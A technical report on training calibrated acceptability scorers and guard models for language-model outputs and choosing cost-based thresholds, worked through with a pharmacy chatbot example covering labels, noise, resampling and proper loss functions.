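# Scoring the acceptability of language-model outputs: training a calibrated classifier and setting thresholds at deployment

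## What an acceptability scorer is and how a threshold turns its score into an action

An acceptability scorer is a classifier that reads a prompt and a language model's candidate output and returns a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the output is acceptable. Depending on the system, acceptable can mean safe, within a company's content policy, or correct. The surrounding software compares the score with a threshold to choose an action. In the simplest design, it either shows the output to the user or refuses.

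The score estimates the probability that an output is acceptable. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, so two companies with the same scorer can reasonably set different thresholds. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues for training the scorer to estimate probabilities and weighing the consequences of errors only when the system acts. A common alternative is to penalise one kind of error more heavily during training, which builds those consequences into the score.

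### One prompt and one output

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chat assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A language model drafts an answer, and the system has to show the draft or refuse. Let Y be 1 if the draft is acceptable under the pharmacy's policy and 0 if it isn't. Y is unknown when the system has to act, so the scorer estimates q, the probability that Y = 1 given only the text of the question and the draft.

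The draft is either acceptable or not, so the probability of 0.98 describes the whole group of drafts that the scorer can't distinguish from it. If 98 in 100 of them are acceptable, q is 0.98 for each. A scorer that also had the customer's medication list could split the group and give this draft a different q, and both values could be correct.

In this report, a false positive means showing an unacceptable output, and a false negative means blocking an acceptable one. Much of the safety literature reverses these terms because its classifiers detect harm, so "positive" means unsafe. A false positive in those papers is a harmless answer that the system blocks. Their scores are reversed too, so a harm probability of 0.02 corresponds to an acceptability score of 0.98.

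People often confuse two properties of a good scorer, calibration and discrimination. A scorer is calibrated if, among outputs with score q, a fraction q are acceptable. Discrimination is how well the scores separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, whatever their numerical values. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly picked acceptable output scores higher than a randomly picked unacceptable one.

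A scorer can rank outputs well without being well calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 answers and 97 are acceptable, which makes the base rate (the share of acceptable outputs in this population) 0.97. One scorer gives 0.999 to each of the 97 good drafts and 0.985 to each of the three bad ones. It ranks perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but it is badly miscalibrated, since none of the drafts at 0.985 are acceptable. If the system shows every draft that scores 0.98 or above, all three bad drafts reach customers. A second scorer gives 0.97 to every draft. It is perfectly calibrated but can't separate good drafts from bad ones, and with the same threshold the system refuses them all, including the 97 good ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a paper on medical classifiers, calls this second scorer the "climatological forecast",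 a term from weather forecasting. It also warns that the AUC measures how a scorer would perform after ideal calibration, which can be much better than how it performs with the scores it actually returns.

The constant scorer's defect is worse, because no threshold helps it. Moving the threshold to 0.99 completely fixes the perfect ranker's decisions, provided somebody has enough labelled drafts to find that value. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, similarly recommended finding the threshold by experiment for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the attributes of an example as independent within each class. Its ranking tends to be right, but its probabilities are usually too extreme.

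### Which components fit the description

Most deployed scorers are smaller than full-size chat models. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts typical latency at half a second to five seconds for a general language model and 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialised one. Roitman also includes "is this response safe to display?" among the decisions that don't need the larger model.

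The best-known type is the guard model, a language model that its developers have trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It writes its verdict as a word, so where does the probability come from? Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual method. Before a language model writes a token (a word or piece of a word) it assigns every possible token a raw score, or logit. One takes the logits of "safe" and "unsafe", ignores all other tokens, and normalises:

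q = e^z(safe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe)).

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of about 3.9 gives 0.98. This calculation does not ensure that the score is calibrated, and Liu and colleagues found that the guard models of the time tended to be overconfident.

Many systems never compute the probability. *SEALGuard* (2025), a guard for Southeast Asian languages, takes the most likely first token as its decision. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) uses a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and calls an output safe when "safe" is more probable than "unsafe". Both rules set the threshold at one half by default. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested a range of thresholds on two fine-tuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked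 at a harm-probability threshold of only about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is in a given deployment, but the result shows that one half is not necessarily the best threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reads the harm probability from the first token's logits and lets the operator set the threshold.

Other guards skip the verdict word and attach a small output layer that returns the probability directly. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built one and compared it with a guard that writes out a chain of reasoning before its verdict. In the reasoning guard, 99.8 percent of the scores were zero or one. When Na limited it to blocking one percent of harmless content, its recall fell to about a tenth of its earlier level. Such a guard may be right most of the time, but an operator has almost no way to make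 it stricter or more lenient. Na tested only one reasoning guard, so this may not hold for all of them.

Answer verifiers are also acceptability scorers. *UCCI* (2026) estimates a calibrated probability that a cheap model's answer is wrong and passes the query to a more expensive model when that probability is high enough. Quality models are acceptability scorers if they are trained on labels for single outputs, such as "good enough" or "not good enough".

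A reward model trained on comparisons is not an acceptability scorer, although it also returns one number per output. In the standard method, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to give the preferred response the higher score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the data constrain only differences between scores within a prompt, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Scores of 3 and 1 imply that raters prefer the first response about 88 percent of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 101. In either case, both responses could be unacceptable. Mapping such a score to a value between 0 and 1 therefore does not turn it into q.

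It is harder to tell what the scores from commercial moderation services mean. OpenAI returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category of harm and describes it as the model's confidence. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration when the underlying model changes. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their tests because one cannot simply read the scores as probabilities. Not reading them that way seems the right default, but a developer can still use a score as a signal and work out from labelled outputs what probability it corresponds to.

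Gans makes this last distinction explicit. He models a trained predictor as something that produces a signal S, and the posterior is the probability that the signal implies, Q = P(Y = 1 | S). For the perfect ranker above, 0.985 was the signal and the posterior was zero. He then maps each part of his model onto a deployed language-model system:

| In Gans's model | In a language-model system |
|---|---|
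| Outcome Y | Whether the candidate output is acceptable |
| Signal S and posterior Q | The scorer's number and the probability of acceptability it implies |
| Preference-free proper loss | Training whose expected loss is lowest only at the true probability |
| Preference-embedded loss | Training that counts one kind of error more heavily |
| Actions and payoffs | Show, refuse, regenerate or escalate, and what each is worth |
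| Decision rule | A threshold, a routing rule or a choice among several candidates |

He limits the strict mapping to scoring and routing modules. Training that changes the language model itself requires different mathematics.

Commercial products have the same parts. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* distinguishes safety filters (the classifiers), safety ratings (their scores) and safety settings (the thresholds that a developer picks). In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a response gets a probability score of 0.954 for dangerous content, which counts as "high", and the filter blocks it. Without changing the classifier, the developer could have set the filter to block from "medium" or "low" upwards, or left it off, which is the default for recent models.

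### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the pharmacy values an acceptable answer at 1, in whatever unit it likes, and reckons that an unacceptable one does 49 units of damage. A refusal is worth 0. If the system shows an output, it gains 1 with probability q and loses 49 with probability 1 − q, so the expected payoff is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × 49 = 50q − 49.

Refusing has a value of 0 whether or not the output is acceptable. Showing the output is at least as good when 50q − 49 ≥ 0, or q ≥ 49/50 = 0.98.

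For the general form, let c_FP be the cost of showing an unacceptable output and c_FN the cost of refusing an acceptable one, with correct decisions costing nothing. Showing has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP and refusing has an expected cost of q × c_FN. Showing is no more expensive when (1 − q) × c_FP ≤ q × c_FN, and solving for q gives the threshold

τ = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

With c_FP = 49 and c_FN = 1 this is 0.98 again. Doubling both costs changes nothing, since only their ratio counts.

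Refusing was worth 0 in the first calculation, but in the second it costs 1 when the output was fine. That 1 is an opportunity cost, the value the pharmacy would have had from showing the answer. Elkan thought this kind of bookkeeping invited mistakes, and his example was the cost table for a well-known set of German credit data. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer, and 0 to either correct decision. But turning someone away leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not they would have repaid, so Elkan insisted that both entries for refusal be equal. He checked the table with four customers, one for each combination of decision and outcome. The bank ends up 4 down with these customers and 4 ahead with four good borrowers, a difference of 8, but the cost table puts the difference at 6.

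The faulty table still gives the right threshold. Lending is worthwhile when the chance of repayment is at least 5/6 under either kind of accounting, because the choice depends only on how lending compares with refusing for each type of customer. What the table gets wrong is totals, and those matter when one compares months or user groups with different base rates. It is safer to find τ from the costs and to report results as payoffs measured from one baseline. (The same data set now serves as the example in scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, the tutorial of a widely used machine-learning library, which says that the default cut-off of 0.5 is "most likely not optimal" for the task.)

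Refusing doesn't have to be worth 0 either. If a needless refusal annoys the customer and the pharmacy loses 1 on top of the value of the missed answer, c_FN becomes 2 and the threshold drops to 49/51, about 0.96.

### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 answers, and a perfectly calibrated scorer assigns each answer one of only five scores. The last column gives the total payoff from showing every answer in each row.

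| Score q | Outputs | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Payoff if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 7,000 | 6,993 | 7 | +6,650 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20 | +1,000 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 630 | 70 | −2,800 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 100 | −4,800 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 90 | −4,400 |

At τ = 0.98 the system shows the top two rows, which contain 9,000 outputs. Of these, 27 are unacceptable, so the payoff is 8,973 − 49 × 27 = 7,650. The system refuses the other 1,000 outputs, 740 of which were acceptable. Loosening the threshold would reduce the payoff, although an operator who saw only the refusal figure would want to do it. Showing the 0.90 row as well adds 630 acceptable outputs and 70 unacceptable ones, for a net loss of 2,800. With the default threshold of 0.5, the system also shows the 0.50 row, and the total payoff falls to 50.

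The example also shows how much the scorer is worth. The base rate is 9,713 in 10,000, or 0.9713, which is below the 0.98 threshold. Without a scorer, the pharmacy's best policy is to refuse everything and earn nothing, since showing everything would lose 4,350. The pharmacy would earn 9,713 with a scorer that always predicted Y correctly, and it earns 7,650 with the one in the table.

This follows from Gans's model, in which the value of choosing after seeing q is the larger of 0 and 50q − 49. That value is zero up to q = 0.98 and then rises steeply, so it is zero at the average belief of 0.9713. If the scorer gives some outputs 0.999 and others 0.10, with the same average, the system can profit by acting on the outputs with high scores and declining those with low scores. Gans proves that the value function is convex for any set of actions and payoffs, so more informative probabilities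 never hurt someone who acts on them optimally.

The formula also shows what trade-off a threshold implies. At a threshold τ, one bad output counts as much as τ/(1 − τ) needless refusals, which is 1 at τ = 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 49 at 0.98. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses when its harm probability reaches 0.43, and has a stricter profile for deployment that refuses at 0.35. These correspond to τ = 0.57 and 0.65. If its probabilities are accurate, each harmful prompt let through counts as much as about 1.3 needless refusals at the first setting and 1.9 at the second. Those ratios look low for a safety filter. The developers chose 0.43 by balancing missed harm against false alarms on a development set, which didn't require them to specify a ratio. Any operator can quickly calculate the implied ratio afterwards as a check.

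The crudest assumption here is that every unacceptable output has the same cost. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for the Gemini API, compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be more likely to count as unsafe, while the second describes something worse, but the API's filters block on probability alone. The default method on Google's enterprise platform also uses a separate severity score. Under the formula, if a mild lapse costs 9 and a grave one costs 999, the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.999. An output with a score of 0.99 should then be sent if the risk is a mild lapse and held back if the risk is a grave one. With a single cost for both, the 49 has to be an average over a mix of harms, and that mix may change.

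*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), which uses nearly the same payoffs for a model that decides whether to carry out a possibly hazardous action, points out that an error in the probability matters only if it crosses the threshold. A scorer that returns 0.60 when the true probability is 0.10 makes a large error, but the pharmacy loses nothing because the system refuses either way. If the scorer returns 0.981 when the true probability is 0.975, the error is less than one percentage point, but it changes the decision, at an expected loss of 0.25 per output. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions. Flores and colleagues conclude that, for one fixed ratio of costs, the scorer only has to put outputs on the correct side of that one threshold. Once the costs or the base rate can change, the scorer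 has to be calibrated over the whole range in which the threshold might fall.

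## Define "acceptable" and collect the labels

A calibrated scorer returns the probability of whatever its training labels record. If the pharmacy's raters marked drafts down only for rudeness, a score of 0.98 means a 98 percent chance that the draft is polite, and no choice of threshold will make that score measure drug safety. Someone therefore has to define Y = 1 before training starts.

### Turning a written policy into a yes or no

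The label should describe the output, but many safety datasets label the prompt instead. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and labelled each reply by whether it complied with a malicious intent. The prompt and reply labels agreed on only 50.46 percent of the 41,944 prompt-reply pairs. About half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66 percent of the replies were labelled harmful. A scorer trained on the prompt labels would therefore block many harmless replies.

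Even with clear instructions, raters can mistakenly judge the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) examines DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations in which 123 people each judged the safety of the chatbot's reply. Some of them consistently marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the reply was fine.

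Most published policies define each category in a sentence or two and leave borderline cases to the rater. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote much longer definitions for Cisco. Their definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. Six language models labelled real ChatGPT conversations using a one-paragraph definition and the long one. Pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000 with the short definition, while the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000 with the long one.

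Models can agree on a bad definition, though. The first definition of harassment excluded political criticism of public figures. When Berlin and Swanda tried it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models, it missed 65 percent of the harassment, including many requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. A later version still missed 48 percent.

The harassment document also instructs raters on caution: "Only flag when all required elements are unambiguously present." Raters who follow this rule record doubtful cases as acceptable because the company wants to avoid needless blocking, and the scorer then learns probabilities of acceptability that are too high. If the decision rule should account for how serious each kind of error is, as Gans argues, raters need a way to record doubt. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) gave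 their raters a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful", with two uncertain grades between. But they merged the four grades into safe and harmful before training, so their classifiers never learned which cases the raters had found doubtful.

### One label or several

For the pharmacy, acceptable might mean that the dosing advice is correct and the tone is polite. A merged label is 1 only if the draft passes both tests. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, a rude one −9 and a dangerous one −999, and no draft fails both tests. Draft A has a 5 percent chance of being rude and a 0.01 percent chance of being dangerous. Its expected payoff is 0.95 − 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.40, so the system should show it. Draft B is certain to be polite but has a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous. Its expected payoff is 0.998 − 1.998 = −1, so the system should withhold it. A calibrated scorer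 trained on merged labels gives A about 0.95 and B 0.998, so any threshold that lets A through also lets B through.

Using a separate scorer for each part of the policy lets the system multiply the probability of each failure by the harm it would do. When one part of the policy changes, only that part needs new labels. Each part can also be labeled by people competent to judge it, so a pharmacist can check the doses and leave the tone to other labelers, since almost anyone can judge that.

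They can share a model. *GLiGuard* (2026) trains one guard with several outputs, including prompt safety, response safety, refusal and the category of harm. *Protect* (2025) keeps a shared base model and trains a small set of extra weights for each of four safety categories. Berlin and Swanda split each category into the user's intent and the content in the conversation. A consumer chatbot may only need to block harmful content, while a company's security team may want to know who keeps asking for it.

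A single scorer is enough if all failures are about equally serious and the policy is stable. It may be more accurate than separate scorers, because each of those has fewer failures to learn from. Under the long harassment definition, one of Berlin and Swanda's samples contained only 16 positive cases. Separate scores are also hard to combine into one probability. If a draft scores 0.99 for dosing and 0.98 for tone, its chance of passing both could be anywhere from 0.97 to 0.98, depending on how the failures overlap.

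Recording each criterion separately makes sense even when training one scorer, because a team can merge the labels later but can't recover them from a single combined label. According to *PolicyMem* (2026), BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and PKU-SafeRLHF can list several violated policies for one item, while WildGuardMix and BingoGuard give only one.

### Majority labels and vote fractions

If ten raters read a draft and seven accept it, the team can record either the majority verdict, 1, or the fraction, 0.7. If the team records fractions, q is the probability that a randomly chosen rater would accept the draft, and if it records majority verdicts, q is the probability that most of a panel would. The second probability depends on the size of the panel. The table assumes that the raters vote independently.

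| Share of all raters who would accept | q from majorities of three | q from majorities of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.901 |
| 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.980 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.999 |

If each label is the majority vote of nine raters, a draft that one rater in five would reject scores 0.98, which just meets the pharmacy's threshold. If each label is instead the fraction of raters who accept the draft, it scores 0.80 and the system rejects it.

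Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, works unchanged when the labels are fractions. If q is the scorer's predicted probability of acceptance, an accepting vote adds −log q to the loss and a rejecting vote adds −log(1 − q). When seven of ten votes accept, the average is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is the loss for a label of 0.7. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that, in general, training on one randomly drawn vote at a time has the same expected loss as training on the fraction. In the paper's tests on images, the calibration error was about 0.019 with either method and 0.070 with majority labels.

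Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, also favour training on fractions. On three datasets, covering images, politeness ratings and language inference but not safety, this reduced the divergence between the predictions and the raters' votes by 32 percent on average, without reducing accuracy. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, is closer to moderation, and its results are less encouraging. Models trained on fractions were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline at predicting which comments raters would disagree about, with an AUC 0.01 to 0.08 higher. A score of 0.7 from a scorer trained this way is therefore weak evidence that raters would split on that particular draft.

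Whether fractional labels are appropriate depends on why raters disagree. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish disagreement caused by misunderstanding the task, by an ambiguous policy, and by different values. Better instructions fix the first and a clearer policy fixes the second, but the third requires someone to decide whose view counts. In one DICES conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters tended to call this unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less tended to call it safe. A majority vote would hide this split, which a pharmacy using such a chatbot ought to know about.

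When a draft can be factually right or wrong, votes are only evidence of which it is. Ten customers may all accept a draft that gets a drug interaction wrong. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) points out that a 60 percent vote share is calibrated only if the leading answer is correct on 60 percent of the questions with that share. One pharmacist's label is more useful than the customers' vote share for dosing advice, though the vote share is probably what the pharmacy wants for tone.

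The team should test the scorer on the same kind of label it was trained on. Suppose 80 percent of raters accept each draft in a set, and the scorer gives each one 0.8. Under majority labels, all of these drafts count as acceptable, so the scores appear to be 0.2 too low even though they match the votes exactly. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) makes this objection to the standard calibration test.

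### How much raters and models disagree

Raw agreement can overstate how well labellers agree on what is harmful, because most outputs are harmless. Two people labelled 1,050 of Mishra and colleagues' prompt–reply pairs and agreed on 92.6 percent. One flagged 161 pairs as harmful and the other flagged 103. At those rates they would have agreed on about 78 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, was 0.66. By these counts, at least one of them flagged 171 pairs, but both flagged only 93 of these.

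Raters agree less on hard cases. Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel WildGuardMix prompts that a classifier had given a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. The new raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.55, and their labels matched the original ones on 72 percent of the prompts.

Berlin and Swanda gave the same long definitions to people and to models, and the models agreed with each other more often. For non-violent crime, three people were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. For harassment the figures were close, at 43 and 38. Much of the difference on crime seems to come from people overriding the policy. The policy listed piracy, but three of four raters didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and there were about 100 similar cases. The models followed the policy more literally, which is an advantage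 if the policy matches what the company intends.

Models also disagree a good deal without a detailed policy. Oesterling and colleagues had five older models label part of BeaverTails, which has no detailed guidelines, and each pair disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of items. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the kappas between pairs of automated safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Disagreement was much lower in Berlin and Swanda's ChatGPT conversations, partly because the definitions were longer, but also because most of those conversations were easy to judge.

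People don't always agree with the models' labels. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark with 13 language settings, individual raters matched the model-made label 81.6 percent of the time overall and 72.6 percent of the time for responses, the texts that an acceptability scorer judges. Protect used a larger teacher model to relabel its training data, and the teacher changed about 21 percent of the original labels, mostly by clearing items wrongly marked as failures.

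A scorer trained on a model's labels estimates the chance that this model would accept the output. Mishra and colleagues' labelling model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed with their two raters 95.4 and 92.6 percent of the time, at least as often as the raters agreed with each other. That is good enough for many purposes, but the scorer will also learn any mistake the model makes consistently. Testing on a sample labelled by experts can reveal such mistakes, but testing on more labels from the same model won't. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) keeps a label when three models agree and sends the other conversations to people. Discarding the disputed conversations would take less work, but the scorer would then never train on the hardest cases.

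### Wrong labels move the threshold

Suppose that each label has a 5 percent chance of being flipped, whatever the draft and whatever the true answer. An acceptable draft then gets the label 1 with probability 0.95, and an unacceptable one gets it with probability 0.05. A scorer that learns these labels perfectly returns

s = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.9q + 0.05.

A draft with a true q of 0.98 gets a score of 0.932, so the pharmacy has to lower the threshold from 0.98 to 0.932. If it doesn't, the system refuses everything, because even a draft that is certain to be acceptable scores only 0.95.

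At high thresholds, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated flip rate, because the range of q from 0.98 to 1 is squeezed into scores between 0.932 and 0.95. If the true flip rate is 4 percent, a threshold of 0.932 lets through drafts with a q as low as 0.97, which lose the pharmacy about half a unit each. If it is 7 percent, no draft can score above 0.93 and the system again refuses everything. The direction of the errors also matters. The threshold is 0.931 if raters wrongly reject 5 percent of acceptable drafts but never pass a bad one (s = 0.95q), and 0.981 if they pass 5 percent of bad drafts but never reject a good one (s = 0.95q + 0.05).

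All these formulas require the error rates to be the same for every kind of draft, but the evidence is against that. The mismatches that Ferrao and colleagues found were concentrated in adversarial prompts, which users write to slip past a safety system. Suppose the flip rate is 1 percent for plain questions and 20 percent for adversarial ones. The scorer then learns 0.98q + 0.01 for the plain questions and 0.6q + 0.2 for the adversarial ones. A draft with a true q of 0.98 scores 0.970 in the first group and 0.788 in the second, but a draft that scores 0.788 in the first group has a q of only 0.79. Because the same score can correspond to different values of q, no single formula can recover q from the score. With a threshold of 0.970, the system refuses every answer to an adversarial prompt. With a threshold of 0.788, it shows answers to plain questions that have about a one-in-five chance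 of being bad when they score near the threshold.

Label flips preserve the ranking of outputs only if they are uniform. If the flip rate varies between groups, experts can relabel a sample from each group to estimate separate error rates, or relabel the whole of the hard group. These corrections don't apply to disagreement over values. If 70 percent of people find a joke acceptable, 0.7 is the right label, and correcting it for noise would overstate how much people agree.

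### Oversampling bad outputs and correcting for it

If 97 percent of drafts are acceptable, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about 300 unacceptable ones. Developers therefore often train the scorer on a higher share of unacceptable drafts than it will receive in use. Mishra and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning did not work well on their data, in which under 4 percent of pairs were harmful. Some of the remedies they tried raised that share to 20 percent, either by repeating harmful pairs or by dropping harmless ones.

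This changes what the scores mean. Write x for the prompt and draft, and π for the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the draft is acceptable are

q/(1 − q) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π/(1 − π)].

The first bracket compares how common such a draft is among acceptable and unacceptable outputs. Resampling at random within each class leaves it alone and changes only the second. If the training set has a base rate of π₀ and the scorer returns s, the correction is to divide out the old base-rate odds and multiply by the new ones. In logarithms that means adding a constant:

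log[q/(1 − q)] = log[s/(1 − s)] + log[π/(1 − π)] − log[π₀/(1 − π₀)].

With a 50/50 training mix, the last term is zero. If 97 percent of outputs are acceptable in deployment, the constant is log(0.97/0.03), about 3.48, which multiplies the odds by about 32.3. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which become 32.3, or a probability of 0.97. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 291, or a probability of about 0.997.

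The pharmacy could instead keep the raw scores and lower its threshold. A threshold of 0.98 is odds of 49, and dividing by 32.3 gives odds of 1.52, or a raw score of about 0.60. If the system applies 0.98 to the raw scores, it refuses every draft between 0.60 and 0.98, all of which are worth showing. It then behaves as if one bad answer did as much harm as 1,584 needless refusals. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) shows that class weights in the loss can distort scores in the same way.

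The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so acceptable drafts in deployment look like acceptable drafts in training, and likewise for unacceptable ones. Flores and colleagues call this label shift. Random resampling within each class satisfies the assumption. Filling the training set with attacks written by a security team violates it, because the pharmacy's real failures are more likely to be wrong doses than successful jailbreaks. Relying on drafts that a live system has already shown also violates it, because the refused drafts usually have no labels.

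Changing the language model may break the assumption too. Among Mishra and colleagues' seven models, the share of harmful replies ranged from 1.5 percent for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.19 percent for Gemma 3 27B. If the scorer was calibrated on Qwen's replies and only the base rate differed, a Gemma reply scored 0.98 would have about a 0.92 probability of being acceptable. But the models also failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven, so collecting new labels is safer than correcting the scores with a formula.

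When the sampling depends on something other than the label, each item needs its own weight. For each category, Berlin and Swanda took 200 conversations that their detection pipeline had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They then reweighted the results to the rate in real traffic, which was 0.88 percent for harassment. Reweighting can't correct for conversations that had no chance of selection, such as borderline ones excluded from the sample.

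Label noise makes oversampling riskier. With a base rate of 0.97 and 5 percent random flips, 10,000 drafts yield 770 labels of "unacceptable", but 485 of those belong to good drafts, so repeating these examples mostly repeats mistakes. Having a pharmacist check the 770 first takes fairly little work and leaves only about 15 wrong labels, all on bad drafts marked acceptable. A team that skips the check should undo the resampling before it undoes the flips, using the recorded base rate of 0.923, which multiplies the odds by 12 instead of 32.3.

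## Choose a training loss that rewards true probabilities

Training needs a loss, a rule that turns the scorer's reported probability and the label into a penalty. Let p be the probability that the scorer reports for a draft and q the true one. If the penalty is ℓ(p, 1) for an acceptable draft and ℓ(p, 0) for an unacceptable one, the expected loss is

L(p, q) = q × ℓ(p, 1) + (1 − q) × ℓ(p, 0).

A loss is proper if reporting the true probability q minimises the expected loss, whatever the value of q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Some popular losses are not proper, so even a scorer that minimises them perfectly returns the wrong probability for some values of q.

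### Where each loss has its minimum

Log loss is the cross-entropy of the last section: −log p for an acceptable draft and −log(1 − p) for an unacceptable one. The slope of its expected value in p is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the only minimum is at p = q.

Brier loss is the squared error, (Y − p)². Its expected value is

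q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only (p − q)², which is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else.

Unlike Brier loss, absolute error, |Y − p|, rewards reporting 0 or 1 instead of the true probability q. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p, so the best report is 1 when q is above one half and 0 when it is below. In the example with 10,000 drafts, the groups with a q of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.90 would all score 1. The pharmacy would show all three groups at any threshold and earn 4,850 instead of 7,650, even if it refused the rest.

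Focal loss multiplies log loss by a factor that shrinks for examples the model already gets right, so training concentrates on hard ones. For an acceptable draft, the loss is −(1 − p)^γ log p, and γ = 2 is a common setting. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero, and that it can understate or overstate the true probability. With γ = 2, the expected loss for a draft with a true probability q of 0.98 is lowest at a score of about 0.81.

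Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with softer values such as 0.95 and 0.05. Log loss then has its minimum at 0.9q + 0.05, the same formula as for labels with a 5 percent chance of being flipped. With smoothing, however, the developer chose the 5 percent and can undo its effect exactly. If the labels also contain 5 percent of real flips, the two effects compound and no draft can score above 0.905.

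| True q | Log or Brier loss | Absolute error | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.949 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.932 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | any value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

With focal loss or label smoothing and a threshold of 0.98, the pharmacy would refuse every draft in the table. Both preserve the ranking, so an operator who knows the formula can convert the scores back. Absolute error destroys the information. (Class-weighted cross-entropy, which counts one kind of error more heavily, also moves the minimum away from q.)

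*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* notes that Mukhoti and colleagues had reported reliable confidence from networks trained with focal loss. Large networks are often overconfident, and focal loss may partly cancel this by pulling scores towards the middle, which could explain the result despite the proof. Relying on two errors to offset each other is risky when the threshold is 0.98, since nothing makes them the same size.

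### What the guarantee leaves out

The proofs find the best p separately for each q. They therefore describe a scorer that can return any value for any draft and minimises the average loss over the whole population of drafts. An actual training run has a finite set of labels, a model of limited capacity and a finite number of optimiser steps.

Training on finite data can make the scores too extreme. Most training drafts carry a single label, so a model large enough to memorise them gets the lowest training loss, under both log loss and Brier loss, by returning 1 for every draft marked acceptable and 0 for the others. The team can catch this overfitting by tracking the loss on held-out drafts and stopping training when that loss starts to rise.

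Limited capacity does less harm in the simplest case, where the scorer loses some discrimination but stays calibrated. Suppose it can't distinguish two equally common kinds of draft, one with a q of 0.999 and the other with a q of 0.90. Under any strictly proper loss, the best single score for both is their average q, 0.9495.

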